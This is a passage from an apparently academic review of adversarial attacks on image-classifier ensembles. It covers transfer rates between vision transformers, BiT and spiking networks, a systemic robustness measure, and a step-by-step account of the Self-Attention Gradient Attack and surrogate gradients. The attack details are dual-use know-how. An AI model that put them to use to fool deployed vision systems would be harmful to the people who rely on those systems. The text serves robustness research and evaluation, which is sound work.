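The charts are weak evidence for this. Each shows a flat slice, around a single image, of a space with thousands of dimensions. Each model's slice follows that model's own gradient, so two models' charts do not cover the same altered images. The chart for the largest BiT model on ImageNet shows the correct label everywhere, even though Auto-PGD fools that model every time. A difference in shape also cannot explain why attacks carry over better in one direction than the other, because the difference is the same whichever model the attack was made on.

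*Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* offers an explanation that does depend on the direction of transfer. It found the same imbalance with attacks that only query the model, so misleading gradients are unlikely to be the cause. Its analysis suggests that the perturbations mostly disturb small local features, to which transformers are less sensitive than convolutional networks.

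The ResNets allow a rough check on this, because they are neither transformers nor BiT models. On CIFAR-10, attacks on ResNets fooled BiT models 17% of the time and transformers 7%, so transformers are harder to fool with images made for another model. Attacks on transformers also fooled ResNets more often (16%) than attacks on BiT models did (8%). Both differences appear on ImageNet too (40% against 24%, and 37% against 18%). Lower sensitivity to local features readily explains the first difference, but explains the second less directly. Whatever the cause, an attacker who can attack only one member of a mixed pair would do better to attack the transformer.

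### The estimate of 36.85%

Low transfer rates can make a mixed ensemble look safe. In an example from Mahmood and colleagues, an ImageNet ensemble of ViT-L-16 at 512 pixels and BiT-152x4 appeared to have 36.85% robust accuracy under random selection when MIM was used to attack the transformer. Attacking the BiT model instead works less well. Only 13.5% of the resulting images fool the transformer, so the average success rate across the two models falls from 63.15% to 56.75%.

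More members would seem to help further. Suppose an ensemble has N members, a direct attack always fools its target, and the result fools each of the others with probability t. The average success rate is then

$$\frac{1 + (N-1)\,t}{N}.$$

If t is 26.3%, the rate at which attacks transfer from the transformer to the BiT model, an ensemble of five members would appear to have 59% robust accuracy, even though each member alone has none. A very large ensemble would approach 73.7%.

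All these figures come from attacks that target only one model, but a white-box attacker can search for a change that fools both members of a pair. For each picture, let S₁ be the set of images within the budget that fool the first model, and S₂ the set that fool the second. Auto-PGD's complete success means that neither set is empty for any picture tested. The transfer rate measures how often an image in S₁, chosen without regard to the second model, is also in S₂. A joint attack succeeds if it finds any image that is in both sets.

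The images that fool one model need not fool the other, so successful direct attacks on each model do not prove that the ensemble is weak. But low transfer does not rule out images that fool both. In the linear example with perpendicular gradients, the transfer rate was zero, yet a change 41% larger than the minimum needed to fool one classifier fooled both. The Self-Attention Gradient Attack, which follows both models' gradients, reduced robust accuracy to below 36.85%.

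Even when the target model is fixed, the transfer rate depends heavily on the attack. When Mahmood and colleagues attacked ViT-L-16 on CIFAR-10, images made with PGD fooled BiT-50x1 17.9% of the time, and images made with MIM fooled it 42.5% of the time. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) found that attacks adapted to transformers carry over even between very different architectures. The gap between attacks has since become much wider. In a benchmark from *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a basic iterative attack on a ResNet also fooled a vision transformer 7.5% of the time, while the best recent attack did so 90.6% of the time.

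### Classifiers on hand-designed features

If low transfer comes from processing images differently, a classifier that does not learn its own features might be even safer. Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* using histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), a hand-designed description of an image. HOG converts the image to greyscale, divides it into small cells, records how strongly the edges in each cell run in a few fixed directions, and rescales these numbers within blocks of neighbouring cells. (These gradients are changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels, not gradients of a loss.) This coarse summary could plausibly discard a small perturbation.

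Hsain and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 images to fool VGG16, a convolutional network, using a perturbation budget of 0.016. They then tested the images on classifiers trained on HOG features, including nearest neighbours, decision trees and support vector machines. Under FGSM, these classifiers lost between 16.6% and 59.1% of their original accuracy, depending on the type of classifier and the HOG settings. AlexNet, another convolutional network, lost 14.4%. Doubling the budget raised the loss for a support vector machine with a curved decision boundary from 58.3% to 82.3%.

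The largest of these losses are hard to interpret because the test used altered versions of the classifiers' training pictures. The support vector machine with a curved boundary labelled 74.3% of its training pictures correctly, but only 33.4% of unfamiliar ones in an earlier check. A classifier that has memorised its training pictures may lose accuracy under almost any change, and the experiment did not compare the attacks with random noise of the same size. The support vector machine with a straight boundary is a better guide because its accuracy was similar on familiar and unfamiliar pictures (42.0% and 41.3%). Its accuracy fell by between 24.5% and 40.5% at the smaller budget, still a larger fall than AlexNet's. One attacked network and one dataset are not enough to establish how strongly attacks carry over to such classifiers in general, but the results do not support the idea that hand-designed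 features block them.

FGSM also did more damage than PGD in all 32 combinations of classifier and settings, although PGD was far stronger against VGG16 itself. Hsain and colleagues suggest that PGD adapts to details specific to VGG16, which HOG does not preserve. The same reversal occurred between neural networks in the 2021 study, where FGSM images made for BiT-50x1 fooled ViT-L-16 4.1% of the time and PGD images only 0.6%. Running PGD on one member of an ensemble and counting the others' errors may therefore make the ensemble look safer than the same test with a simpler attack such as FGSM.

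### Robust training can make different models fail together

Bui and colleagues concluded that an ensemble needs members that can withstand direct attacks. The usual way to get them is adversarial training, but *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) found that attacks on models trained this way carry over better to other models. The team adversarially trained 36 convolutional networks and transformers on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 0.008. In the main test, they attacked ordinary and adversarially trained versions of four small models, then gave the resulting images to both versions of eight larger ones.

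The attack was momentum integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over 20 copies of a picture at increasing brightness and adds momentum between steps. It had a budget of 0.063 and used 2,000 pictures. The table shows the average accuracy of the larger models:

| Model attacked | Ordinary models tested | Adversarially trained models tested |
|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered pictures) | 78.3% | 64.3% |
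| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Adversarial training protected models fairly well against images made to fool ordinary models, but poorly against images made to fool other adversarially trained models. This also held across architectures. Attacks on three ordinary convolutional networks cut the accuracy of an ordinary transformer from 83.8% to an average of 52.4%. When all the models had adversarial training, the transformer's accuracy fell from 68.2% to 19.3%. Adversarially training both models in a mixed pair may therefore remove some of the difference between them that made the pair attractive.

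Awad and colleagues think adversarial training leads different models to rely on the same visible parts of an object, so changes to those parts would fool many models at once. In a picture of an ostrich, the pixels that most influenced an adversarially trained network were on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied more on feather texture and background. The explanation is plausible, but the maps of influential pixels cover only a few examples.

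A more serious limitation is that the attack's budget was eight times the one used in training. Even direct PGD attacks with a budget of 0.02, less than a third of that in the main test, left all 36 adversarially trained models with under 13% accuracy. Models of different designs might share fewer failures within the budget they trained on, where they still have some robustness to combine.

### Counting the attacks needed to break a pool

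A transfer rate describes one attacked model and one tested model. For larger collections, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, propose counting how many different altered inputs an attacker needs. Take a pool of M models and an input x. For each altered input x′ within the budget, let C(x′) be the set of models that it fools. If the attacker wants to fool at least a fraction 1 − δ of the pool, the systemic adversarial robustness (SAR) is

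$$\mathrm{SAR}_{1-\delta} = \frac{1}{M}\,\min\Big\{\,|V| \;:\; \Big|\bigcup_{x' \in V} C(x')\Big| \ge (1-\delta)\,M \Big\},$$

where V is a set of altered inputs and |V| is its size. A model counts as fooled if at least one input in V fools it. Suppose the attacker wants to fool 17 of 20 models. If one altered image fools all 17, SAR is 1/20, or 0.05. If every altered image fools at most one model, the attacker needs 17 images and SAR is 0.85. If no set of images can fool enough models, the definition sets SAR to 1.

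For a pair of models that the attacker wants to fool completely, SAR is 0.5 if a single image within the budget can fool both, and 1 otherwise. The transfer rates between transformers and BiT models do not show whether such an image exists.

Computing SAR exactly is impractical for large pools, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimate it step by step. They attack all the models at once by following the average of their loss gradients, record which ones the resulting image fools, and repeat the attack on the rest until they have fooled enough. If the joint attack fools none of the remaining models, they attack one of them alone. The number of images found this way is never below the true minimum, so a weak attack makes the pool look more robust than it is. They prove that the count is at most 1 + (ln τ)/α times the minimum, where τ is the number of models to fool. The bound holds if the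 joint attack fools, at every step, at least α times as many models as the best possible image would. With a perfect attack (α = 1) and 20 models to fool, the bound still allows a count about four times the minimum, and in practice nobody knows α.

The first test of the measure used three pools of 20 classifiers for handwritten digits from MNIST. The least diverse pool contained small, fully connected networks that differed only in their random starting weights. In the second, the networks also differed in their training data and settings. The most diverse pool added different architectures, most of them convolutional. At a budget of 0.05, this last pool had a substantially higher SAR than the other two, and its SAR remained higher as the budget grew.

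That result agrees with the 2021 finding that attacks carry over less between different designs, but diversity may not be the only cause. The most diverse pool was also more accurate on ordinary digits (99.2% on average, against 98.0% and 98.3% for the others), and its models may have been harder to fool individually. SAR does not cleanly separate the two explanations, because a pool gets the maximum value of 1 whenever too many of its models resist every attack.

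In a second experiment, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 as a teacher, used it to label 240,000 further images of digits, and trained the 20 models of the most diverse pool on those labels. An attacker then needed substantially fewer distinct images to fool 85% of the pool, although attacks on individual models succeeded about as often as before. The models shared more weaknesses even though their architectures were just as varied.

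The teacher's labels may not be the cause, because all 20 models also trained on the same new images. The pool was compared with itself before this training, and there was no comparison pool trained on the same images with human labels. In either case, a defender cannot use architecture alone to judge how differently two models will fail. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report a similar loss of systemic robustness in groups of language models trained on the outputs of a common model.

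## The Self-Attention Gradient Attack on a transformer and a convolutional network

Even if few attacks transfer between a transformer and a BiT model, a single altered image within the budget might still fool both. In the 2021 study that measured the low transfer rates, Mahmood and colleagues also searched for such images directly. Their Self-Attention Gradient Attack (SAGA) adds up weighted gradients from every member of the ensemble and follows the sum, much as PGD follows the gradient of one model. They tested this white-box attack mainly on pairs of one transformer and one BiT model, under random selection.

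### The attack step by step

Let V be the set of transformers in the ensemble and K the set of convolutional networks. The attacker starts from the original image and repeats these operations:

1. Compute the gradient of each member's loss with respect to every pixel value of the current image, x⁽ⁱ⁾.
2. For each transformer v, build a map φ_v of how strongly the transformer attends to each part of the image.
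3. Multiply the transformer's gradient by this map, entry by entry.
4. Multiply each member's gradient by a weight, α, and add the results. The sum is the blended gradient, G.
5. Move every pixel value by a fixed step, ε_s, up where G is positive and down where it is negative.
6. Clip the image so that no pixel value leaves the perturbation budget or the valid range from 0 to 1.

In symbols, with L_k and L_v for the members' losses and ⊙ for entry-by-entry multiplication, the blend and the step are

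$$G(x^{(i)}) = \sum_{v \in V} \alpha_v \big(\phi_v \odot \nabla_x L_v(x^{(i)}, y)\big) \;+\; \sum_{k \in K} \alpha_k \nabla_x L_k(x^{(i)}, y) ,$$

$$x^{(i+1)} = x^{(i)} + \varepsilon_s \, \mathrm{sign}\big(G(x^{(i)})\big).$$

Mahmood and colleagues state the budget as a constraint on the resulting image and leave clipping out of the formula. *Pelta* (2023), a proposal for shielding transformers against such attacks, uses SAGA with a step of 0.0031, so ten steps in the same direction would use up a budget of 0.031. If the ensemble's models take images of different sizes, the attacker must also backpropagate each gradient through the resizing so that all the gradients refer to the same pixels.

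SAGA is PGD without a random start when it attacks one convolutional network, with a weight of 1, and no transformer. It adds the choice of weights and the attention map to PGD.

### Attention roll-out

The map comes from attention roll-out, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020 in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. Each attention head i in layer l has a matrix W_{l,i}. Row p of the matrix lists the weights with which patch p mixes in the contents of all the patches, and these weights sum to one. A transformer also adds each layer's input to its output, so part of a patch's content passes through unmixed. Roll-out represents this by giving half the weight to the attention matrix and half to the identity matrix, I. It then averages over the n_h heads in each layer and multiplies the results across the n_l layers:

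$$A_l = 0.5\,\frac{1}{n_h}\sum_{i=1}^{n_h} W_{l,i} + 0.5\,I , \qquad R = A_{n_l} \cdots A_2\, A_1 .$$

Take an image with only two patches and a transformer with two layers. Suppose that in the first layer, patch 1 gives 80% of its attention to itself and 20% to patch 2, while patch 2 gives 40% to patch 1 and 60% to itself. In the second layer, both patches divide their attention equally. Then

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}, \quad R = A_2 A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.725 & 0.275 \\ 0.375 & 0.625 \end{pmatrix}.$$

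By this measure, 72.5% of patch 1's final content comes from patch 1 itself and 27.5% from patch 2. ViT-L-16 has 24 layers of 16 heads each, so its roll-out multiplies 24 such matrices.

R has a row and a column for each patch, but the attack needs one number for each pixel. The natural way to get these numbers is to take the row for the class token (the extra entry that a ViT processes alongside the patches and passes to its classifier), arrange it as a grid, and enlarge the grid to the size of the image.

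The formula that Mahmood and colleagues print differs from this in two ways:

$$\phi_v = \Big( \prod_{l=1}^{n_l} \Big[ \sum_{i=1}^{n_h} \big(0.5\,W_{l,i} + 0.5\,I\big) \Big] \Big) \odot x .$$

First, the printed formula sums over the heads, although the accompanying text describes an average. The sum is 16 times the average in every layer, so after 24 layers the printed map is 16²⁴ times as large, or about 8 × 10²⁸. If the experiments had used the sum, the transformer's gradient would have been far larger than the other member's at equal weights. On CIFAR-10 the opposite happened, and the attack with equal weights barely affected the transformer. The attack must therefore have used an average or rescaled the map in some other way.

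The second difference is the multiplication by the image, x, for which Mahmood and colleagues give no reason. It gives the transformer's gradient more weight at bright pixels than at dark ones. At a black pixel the map is zero, and only the convolutional network influences the step. If a program rescaled pixel values to run from −1 to 1 before this multiplication, the map would be negative at dark pixels, and the attack would move those pixels in the direction that helps the transformer. Anyone reproducing SAGA therefore has to check that pixel values run from 0 to 1 at this step.

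The printed map also has no step number, so it is unclear whether the attacker recomputes it as the image changes. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues, 2022) gives the map a step number in a later attack, which suggests that the later attack recomputes it.

### One pixel value

The weights and the map matter because the attack uses only the sign of the blend. Suppose that at one pixel value the transformer's gradient is +0.002 and the BiT model's is −5. Raising the value would hurt the transformer slightly, and lowering it would hurt the BiT model a great deal more. (The gradients are invented, but the second pair of weights below is the one used on CIFAR-10.)

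| Weights (ViT, BiT) | Attention value | Blended gradient | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | −2.499 | Down, against the BiT model |
| 0.9998, 0.0002 | 1 | +0.001 | Up, against the transformer |
| 0.9998, 0.0002 | 0.2 | −0.0006 | Down, against the BiT model |

With equal weights, the transformer contributes 0.001 to a sum of about −2.5 and does not affect the step. With unequal weights, the BiT model contributes only −0.001, so the transformer's contribution of about +0.002 makes the sum positive. If the transformer's attention to this part of the image is low, its contribution falls to 0.0004 and the sum becomes negative again.

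In general, where the two gradients have opposite signs, the step goes against the transformer when

$$\alpha_v\, \phi_v\, |g_v| \;>\; \alpha_k\, |g_k| ,$$

where g_v and g_k are the two gradients at that pixel value. In the example this happens at attention values above 0.5.

Where the members' gradients have the same sign, any positive weights and any positive attention map give the same step. The map therefore changes the attack only at pixel values where the gradients have opposite signs, by helping to decide the direction of the step. Against a single transformer it changes nothing, because multiplying a gradient by a positive number doesn't change its sign. The exception is a map value of exactly zero, which leaves the pixel unchanged. Despite the attack's name, its use of attention doesn't reveal a special weakness of transformers.

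### Why the weights are so unequal

On CIFAR-10 the transformer's weight was about 5,000 times the BiT model's. The usual loss probably explains part of this difference. It is minus the logarithm of p, the probability that the model gives to the correct label, and its slope with respect to that label's logit is p − 1. When p is 99.99%, the slope has size 0.0001. Once the attack has pushed p down to 1%, the slope has size 0.99, nearly 10,000 times as large.

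An attack with equal weights can therefore get stuck on one member. Whichever model is fooled first then has a much larger gradient and dominates the combined gradient, so the attack keeps raising the loss of a model it has already fooled. The CIFAR-10 results fit this explanation, since the equal-weight attack fooled the BiT model on 99.9% of images but the transformer on only 5.1%. Attacks on this BiT model alone can fool the transformer more often, 13.7% of the time.

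Rounding can also make a transformer's gradients too small. Jain and Dutta (2024), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, trace this to the softmax, the function that turns scores into attention weights. It can produce numbers so small that the computer rounds them to zero, which masks the gradient and weakens standard attacks such as PGD. Multiplying a zero gradient by a larger weight still gives zero, so this problem could also limit SAGA.

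The attention map is probably another reason for the large weight. If the attention values over 196 patches sum to one, they average about 0.005, and multiplying by the image makes them smaller. A ratio of 5,000 between the weights would then give an effective ratio of about 25 or less. Mahmood and colleagues do not say how they scaled the map, so the published weights do not reliably show the relative size of the two models' gradients.

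The right weights depend on the pair of models, and the transformer doesn't always need the larger one. When Mahmood and colleagues paired ViT-L-16 with ResNet-164, equal weights worked better against the transformer than against the ResNet, so they gave the transformer a weight of only 0.01.

### How often SAGA fools each member

For the main tests, Mahmood and colleagues used 1,000 correctly classified images from each dataset and their usual perturbation budgets. The transformer was ViT-L-16, in its 512-pixel version for ImageNet. The convolutional network was BiT-101x3 for the CIFAR datasets and BiT-152x4 for ImageNet. The attack's average success rate was 74.0% on CIFAR-10, 84.4% on CIFAR-100 and 91.8% on ImageNet. Robust accuracy on ImageNet was therefore 8.2%, far below the 36.85% estimated from transfer rates alone.

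They also report how each member did, from which one can work out limits on the joint success rate. On CIFAR-10 with tuned weights, the transformer kept 27.3% robust accuracy and the BiT model 24.7%, so the attack fooled them on 72.7% and 75.3% of images. The two shares add up to 148.0%, so at least 48.0% of the images must have fooled both. The joint rate also cannot exceed the smaller share, 72.7%. The same calculation gives the last column of this table:

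| Pair and dataset | Weights (ViT, partner) | ViT robust accuracy | Partner's robust accuracy | Average success | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT and BiT, CIFAR-10 | 0.5, 0.5 | 94.9% | 0.1% | 52.5% | 5.0–5.1% |
| ViT and BiT, CIFAR-10 | 0.9998, 0.0002 | 27.3% | 24.7% | 74.0% | 48.0–72.7% |
| ViT and BiT, CIFAR-100 | 0.9985, 0.0015 | 16.7% | 14.5% | 84.4% | 68.8–83.3% |
| ViT and BiT, ImageNet | 0.5, 0.5 | 56.7% | 0.2% | 71.5% | 43.1–43.3% |
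| ViT and BiT, ImageNet | 0.99, 0.01 | 13.3% | 12.0% | 87.3% | 74.7–86.7% |
| ViT and ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.5, 0.5 | 7.3% | 38.3% | 77.2% | 54.4–61.7% |
| ViT and ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.01, 0.99 | 15.1% | 14.8% | 85.0% | 70.1–84.9% |

Tuning the weights matters much more than the average success rate suggests. On CIFAR-10, it raised the average from 52.5% to 74.0% and joint success from about 5% to at least 48%. The higher average would affect a defender who uses random selection. Joint success is more important for a defender who rejects any image on which the members disagree, because with equal weights almost every altered image would have caused a disagreement.

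On the same dataset, the pair with a ResNet kept 15.0% mean robust accuracy, compared with 26.0% for the pair with a BiT model. A defender going by transfer rates alone would have picked the ResNet, the less robust partner, because attacks on ViT-L-16 fool ResNet-164 14.8% of the time and BiT-101x3 44.7% of the time. Two pairs are too few to show that transfer rates are misleading in general.

The published ImageNet figure of 91.8% does not match the per-member results, which give 87.3%. Mahmood and colleagues do not explain the difference, but it is too small to affect the conclusion.

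The other problem is the equal-weight result for CIFAR-100, which the table above leaves out. It gives the transformer 3.7% robust accuracy and the BiT model 48.9%, so the transformer appears easier to fool. The tuned weights put more emphasis on attacking the transformer, which should lower its robust accuracy, but it rises to 16.7% while the BiT model's falls to 14.5%. The two equal-weight entries are most likely in the wrong order, since swapping them would match the pattern on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The same row appears in the supplement to the conference version, *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples Supplemental Material*, so the error, if it is one, was not corrected between versions. A swap would not affect the average success rate of 73.7% or the joint rate, which lies between 47.4% and 51.1% in either order.

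*Attacking the Spike* (Xu, Mahmood and colleagues, 2022) also confuses average with joint success. It lists the 2021 study among those that count an attack as successful only if it fools every member. But the study's 74.0% is the average of the two members' rates, 72.7% and 75.3%, and the share of images that fooled both cannot exceed 72.7%.

### How much blending gains over attacking one member

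SAGA needs the BiT model's gradient on CIFAR-10, even though the model's weight is only 0.0002. If that weight were zero and nothing else changed, SAGA would amount to PGD on the transformer. Mahmood and colleagues found that PGD fools ViT-L-16 on 98.8% of images, but that the resulting images fool BiT-101x3 only 18.3% of the time. SAGA fools the BiT model 75.3% of the time. Including the BiT gradient therefore raises the attack's success rate against the BiT model by 57 percentage points and lowers it against the transformer by 26.

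A harder comparison is with MIM, whose momentum helps its images carry over to other models. Mahmood and colleagues used the best such attack on a single member as a baseline, and SAGA beat it on all three datasets. The size of the gain can be estimated from their separate results for direct attacks on the transformer and for transfer to the BiT model:

| Dataset | ViT fooled by MIM | BiT fooled by MIM on the ViT | Average | SAGA average |
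|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.1% | 44.7% | 69.4% | 74.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 95.3% | 50.0% | 72.7% | 84.4% |
| ImageNet | 100% | 26.3% | 63.2% | 91.8% |

These averages are approximate because the direct attacks used 20 steps and the transfer attacks used ten. SAGA's advantage is very large on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 it is less than five percentage points, so an attacker who knew nothing about the BiT model would have done nearly as well against random selection.

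SAGA has a clearer advantage in joint success. MIM images made on the transformer can fool both models at most as often as they fool the BiT model, so their joint success is at most 44.7% on CIFAR-10 and 26.3% on ImageNet. SAGA's is at least 48.0% on CIFAR-10 and 74.7% on ImageNet. This version of SAGA lacks the momentum that Rathbun and colleagues added later, so the comparison probably understates the benefit of blending.

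The 26.0% mean robust accuracy left on CIFAR-10 is an upper bound. The published version of SAGA uses neither momentum nor an adaptive step size, and a stronger attack might lower the figure, as happened with ADP. Still, the result shows that it was harder for SAGA to fool both models with the same image than to fool either alone.

### What the attention map adds

It is much less clear that SAGA needs the attention map. Mahmood and colleagues compared SAGA with a "basic" attack that adds up the members' gradients without weights or a map. SAGA did better on all three datasets, but either the weights or the map could be responsible. The table of weights shows that tuning them while keeping the map raised average success on CIFAR-10 by 21.5 points.

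Comparing the basic attack with SAGA at equal weights would not isolate the map's effect either. If most of the map's values are well below one, including it also reduces the transformer's overall share of the blend. A fair test would set every value in the map to one, retune the weights, and compare the best result with full SAGA's.

No published test seems to isolate the effect of the attention map. Rathbun and colleagues keep the map in their attack and use a matrix of ones for members that are not transformers. Xu and colleagues do the same in an attack that learns its weights. They test which parts of their attack matter, but on pairs of spiking networks, for which the map is all ones. Their results show that blending can work well without attention, because the attack fooled both members of one pair with no transformer on 90.4% of CIFAR-10 images.

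There are theoretical reasons to doubt that the map helps. The transformer's gradient already reflects attention, since the chain rule passes through every attention layer. If the transformer gives a patch almost no attention, the gradient for its pixels will usually be small, and multiplying by the map counts the same influence twice. Roll-out is also a rougher measure than the gradient because it uses only the attention weights and skip connections, and omits the other layers that determine how a patch affects the output.

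A small example shows how the map can do harm. Consider two pixel values, A and B, at which the members disagree, and suppose the gradients already include the weights:

| | Transformer's gradient | BiT model's gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel value A | +4 | −1 |
| Pixel value B | +1 | −4 |

The best compromise is to raise A, which affects the transformer's loss more, and lower B, which affects the BiT model's loss more. A one-unit step in each raises the transformer's loss by 4 − 1 = 3 and the BiT model's by −1 + 4 = 3. Following the sum of the gradients gives this step.

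If the map is instead 0.05 at A and 1 at B, the transformer's gradient at A shrinks to 0.2. The attack then lowers both values, and the transformer's loss falls by 5. Multiplying the transformer's weight by 4.5 makes the attack lower A and raise B, which reduces each model's loss by 3. Multiplying it by more than 5 makes the attack raise both values, and the BiT model's loss falls by 5. With this map, no choice of weights produces the step that raises both losses.

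This holds more generally when the losses are close to linear. To raise both losses at once, the attacker should follow the transformer's gradient at the pixel values where it is largest relative to the other model's. Giving each model one fixed weight across the whole image produces this rule, and a map that varies across the image can only match the rule or depart from it. No single step within the perturbation cap can raise both losses by more than some fixed-weight blend does.

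Real loss functions are curved, and SAGA takes many steps, so this does not prove that the map is useless. Attention might be higher in areas where the gradient stays reliable for longer as the image changes. The map also differs from image to image, so it could offset some of the error from using the same weights on every image. Both ideas are plausible but have no experimental support here. Until someone runs the comparison, the safest reading is that the weighted blend broke the ensemble and the attention map may or may not have helped.

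### Undefended members, untargeted attacks and fixed weights

All the ensemble members in these tests were ordinary models, with almost no individual robustness for diversity to increase. Mahmood and colleagues also trained some transformers adversarially. One version of ViT-L-16 kept 33.6% robust accuracy under Auto-PGD on CIFAR-10, although its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 99.1% to 85.3%. Their SAGA results do not include such models, so we cannot tell from them how a pair of robust members would perform.

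SAGA is also untargeted. It raises each member's loss on the correct label but does not make the members agree on a wrong one, so the joint success rate is only an upper limit on the attacker's success under consensus with rejection. A targeted version would follow the blended gradient towards one chosen wrong label. The formula would need only a small change, but the attack would be harder to achieve, particularly on ImageNet with its 1,000 categories.

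SAGA's fixed weights are a weakness. Xu and colleagues point out that the attack uses the same weights for every image and step, so the weights have to suit most images at once, and that its success drops sharply when they are badly chosen. The balance between the gradients can also change greatly during an attack, as one model's confidence falls before the other's. Larger ensembles need more weights, and the published tests cover only pairs of models.

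A real white-box attacker would not have to accept these restrictions. With copies of both models, the attacker can check whether an altered image fools them before submitting it and, if it doesn't, try weighting the two models differently. Success rates measured with a single weighting therefore understate how often such an attacker could succeed. An attacker without the models' parameters can do none of this, and the same two models were much more robust in black-box tests.

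## Automatic weighting and spiking networks

SAGA's success depends on its weights, which the attacker must choose in advance and use on every image. Xu and colleagues developed Auto-SAGA, which instead adjusts each member's weight as the attack proceeds. They tested it mainly on pairs that include a spiking neural network (SNN), whose units send binary pulses. People build SNNs mostly to save energy, and Xu and colleagues estimate that an ordinary ResNet uses 12.6 times as much energy on CIFAR-10 as a spiking one. SNNs also look promising as ensemble members, because attacks on transformers rarely fool them and their gradients are hard to compute.

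### How a spiking neuron works

A spiking network processes a picture over several time steps, between 4 and 30 in these experiments. Each neuron keeps a running total, the membrane potential V, and sends a pulse when it reaches a threshold ϑ:

$$V_t = \sum_i w_i S_{i,t} + \alpha V_{t-1} - \vartheta\, O_{t-1}, \qquad O_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } V_t \ge \vartheta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

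Here S_i are the inputs, w_i their weights and O the output. The factor α makes the potential decay between steps, and subtracting ϑ after a pulse resets the potential.

Suppose α is 0.9, the threshold is 1, and the neuron receives a total input of 0.6 at every step. Its potential is 0.60, 1.14, 0.63 and 1.16 over the first four steps, so it fires at the second and fourth. If an attacker raises the input to 0.61, the potential becomes 0.61, 1.16, 0.65 and 1.20, and the neuron still fires at the same two steps. Because the output has not changed, its slope is zero. The slope is zero everywhere except exactly at the threshold, where the output jumps and has no slope. The chain rule multiplies by this slope at every neuron, so the true gradient is zero for almost every image and gives the attacker no direction to follow.

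A surrogate gradient gets round this. The network runs forwards with real pulses, but when the attacker computes the gradient backwards, a smooth function replaces the slope of the step. One common choice, based on the arctangent, is

$$\frac{dO}{dV} \approx \frac{1}{1 + \pi^2 (V - \vartheta)^2}.$$

This surrogate is 1 at the threshold and decreases on either side. In the example it is 0.39 at the first step and 0.84 at the second, when the potential is closer to the threshold. Other surrogates are shaped like a triangle, a bell curve or a rectangle.

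Designers use the same trick to train spiking networks. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) points out that an attacker may be unable to tell which surrogate the designer used, because the surrogate has no effect on the finished network's outputs. This gives little protection against a white-box attacker, who can try several surrogates.

### How much the surrogate matters

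Xu and colleagues ran Auto-PGD with different surrogates on networks trained with HIRE, a defence for spiking networks that adds specially crafted noise to the input during training. The perturbation budget was 0.031, and the table gives the attack's success rate:

| Surrogate | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Spike-timing-dependent (STDB) | 98.5% | 68.0% |
| Fast sigmoid | 93.6% | 80.8% |
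| Arctangent | 91.1% | 95.4% |
| Piecewise linear | 80.7% | 95.9% |
| Bell curve | 80.7% | 95.8% |
| Rectangle | 69.1% | 94.9% |
| Sigmoid | 65.8% | 37.9% |
| Piecewise exponential | 31.3% | 26.2% |

A tester who used only the piecewise exponential would have measured 68.7% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 network, but the true figure is at most 1.5%. This is gradient masking caused by the tester's choice of surrogate gradient. For an undefended spiking VGG network, the results ranged even more widely, from 17.4% with the fast sigmoid to 94.6% with the arctangent.

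No surrogate is reliably the best. The piecewise exponential was the least effective against both HIRE networks but the most effective against two spiking ResNets on ImageNet. Earlier research found that the choice of surrogate makes little difference when training a spiking network. Perhaps this is because the weights can adapt to an imprecise gradient during training, whereas an attacker has to work with fixed weights.

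### Which weaknesses spiking networks share

Xu and colleagues then measured transfer rates on CIFAR-10, using the arctangent surrogate and keeping the highest rate from four attacks. Some of the spiking networks were trained from scratch, while others were converted, starting with the weights of an ordinary convolutional network.

| First model | Second model | Attack on first fools second | Attack on second fools first |
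|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L-16 | Spiking ResNet, from scratch | 8.1% | 4.8% |
| ViT-L-16 | Spiking VGG, from scratch | 10.0% | 6.5% |
| Convolutional VGG | Spiking ResNet, from scratch | 14.4% | 19.6% |
| Convolutional VGG | Spiking VGG, from scratch | 65.4% | 44.0% |
| Convolutional VGG | Spiking VGG, converted | 98.6% | 73.7% |

Attacks rarely transfer between transformers and spiking networks, but they very often transfer from a convolutional network to a spiking one that inherited its weights. The transfer rate reached 99.1% from a ResNet to its converted spiking version. Xu and colleagues conclude that spiking networks trained from scratch do not share weaknesses with convolutional networks in this way. The spiking ResNet results are consistent with this, but attacks on the convolutional VGG fooled the spiking VGG trained from scratch about two thirds of the time.

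The binary pulses therefore do not seem to block transfer. Converted networks also send pulses, but they fail on much the same images as the networks they came from. Attacks on the convolutional VGG fooled the converted ResNet 82.5% of the time and the ordinary ResNet 83.1% of the time. Pulses also do not explain the low transfer from transformers, since attacks on ViT-L-16 fooled the convolutional VGG, which sends no pulses, only 9.9% of the time. A defender who adds a converted network to an ensemble that already contains the original gains very little diversity.

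### How Auto-SAGA sets the weights

Auto-SAGA moves the image in the same way as SAGA, by following the sign of a blended gradient:

$$x^{(i+1)} = x^{(i)} + \varepsilon_s\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_m \alpha_m^{(i)} \odot \phi_m \odot \nabla_x L_m\Big).$$

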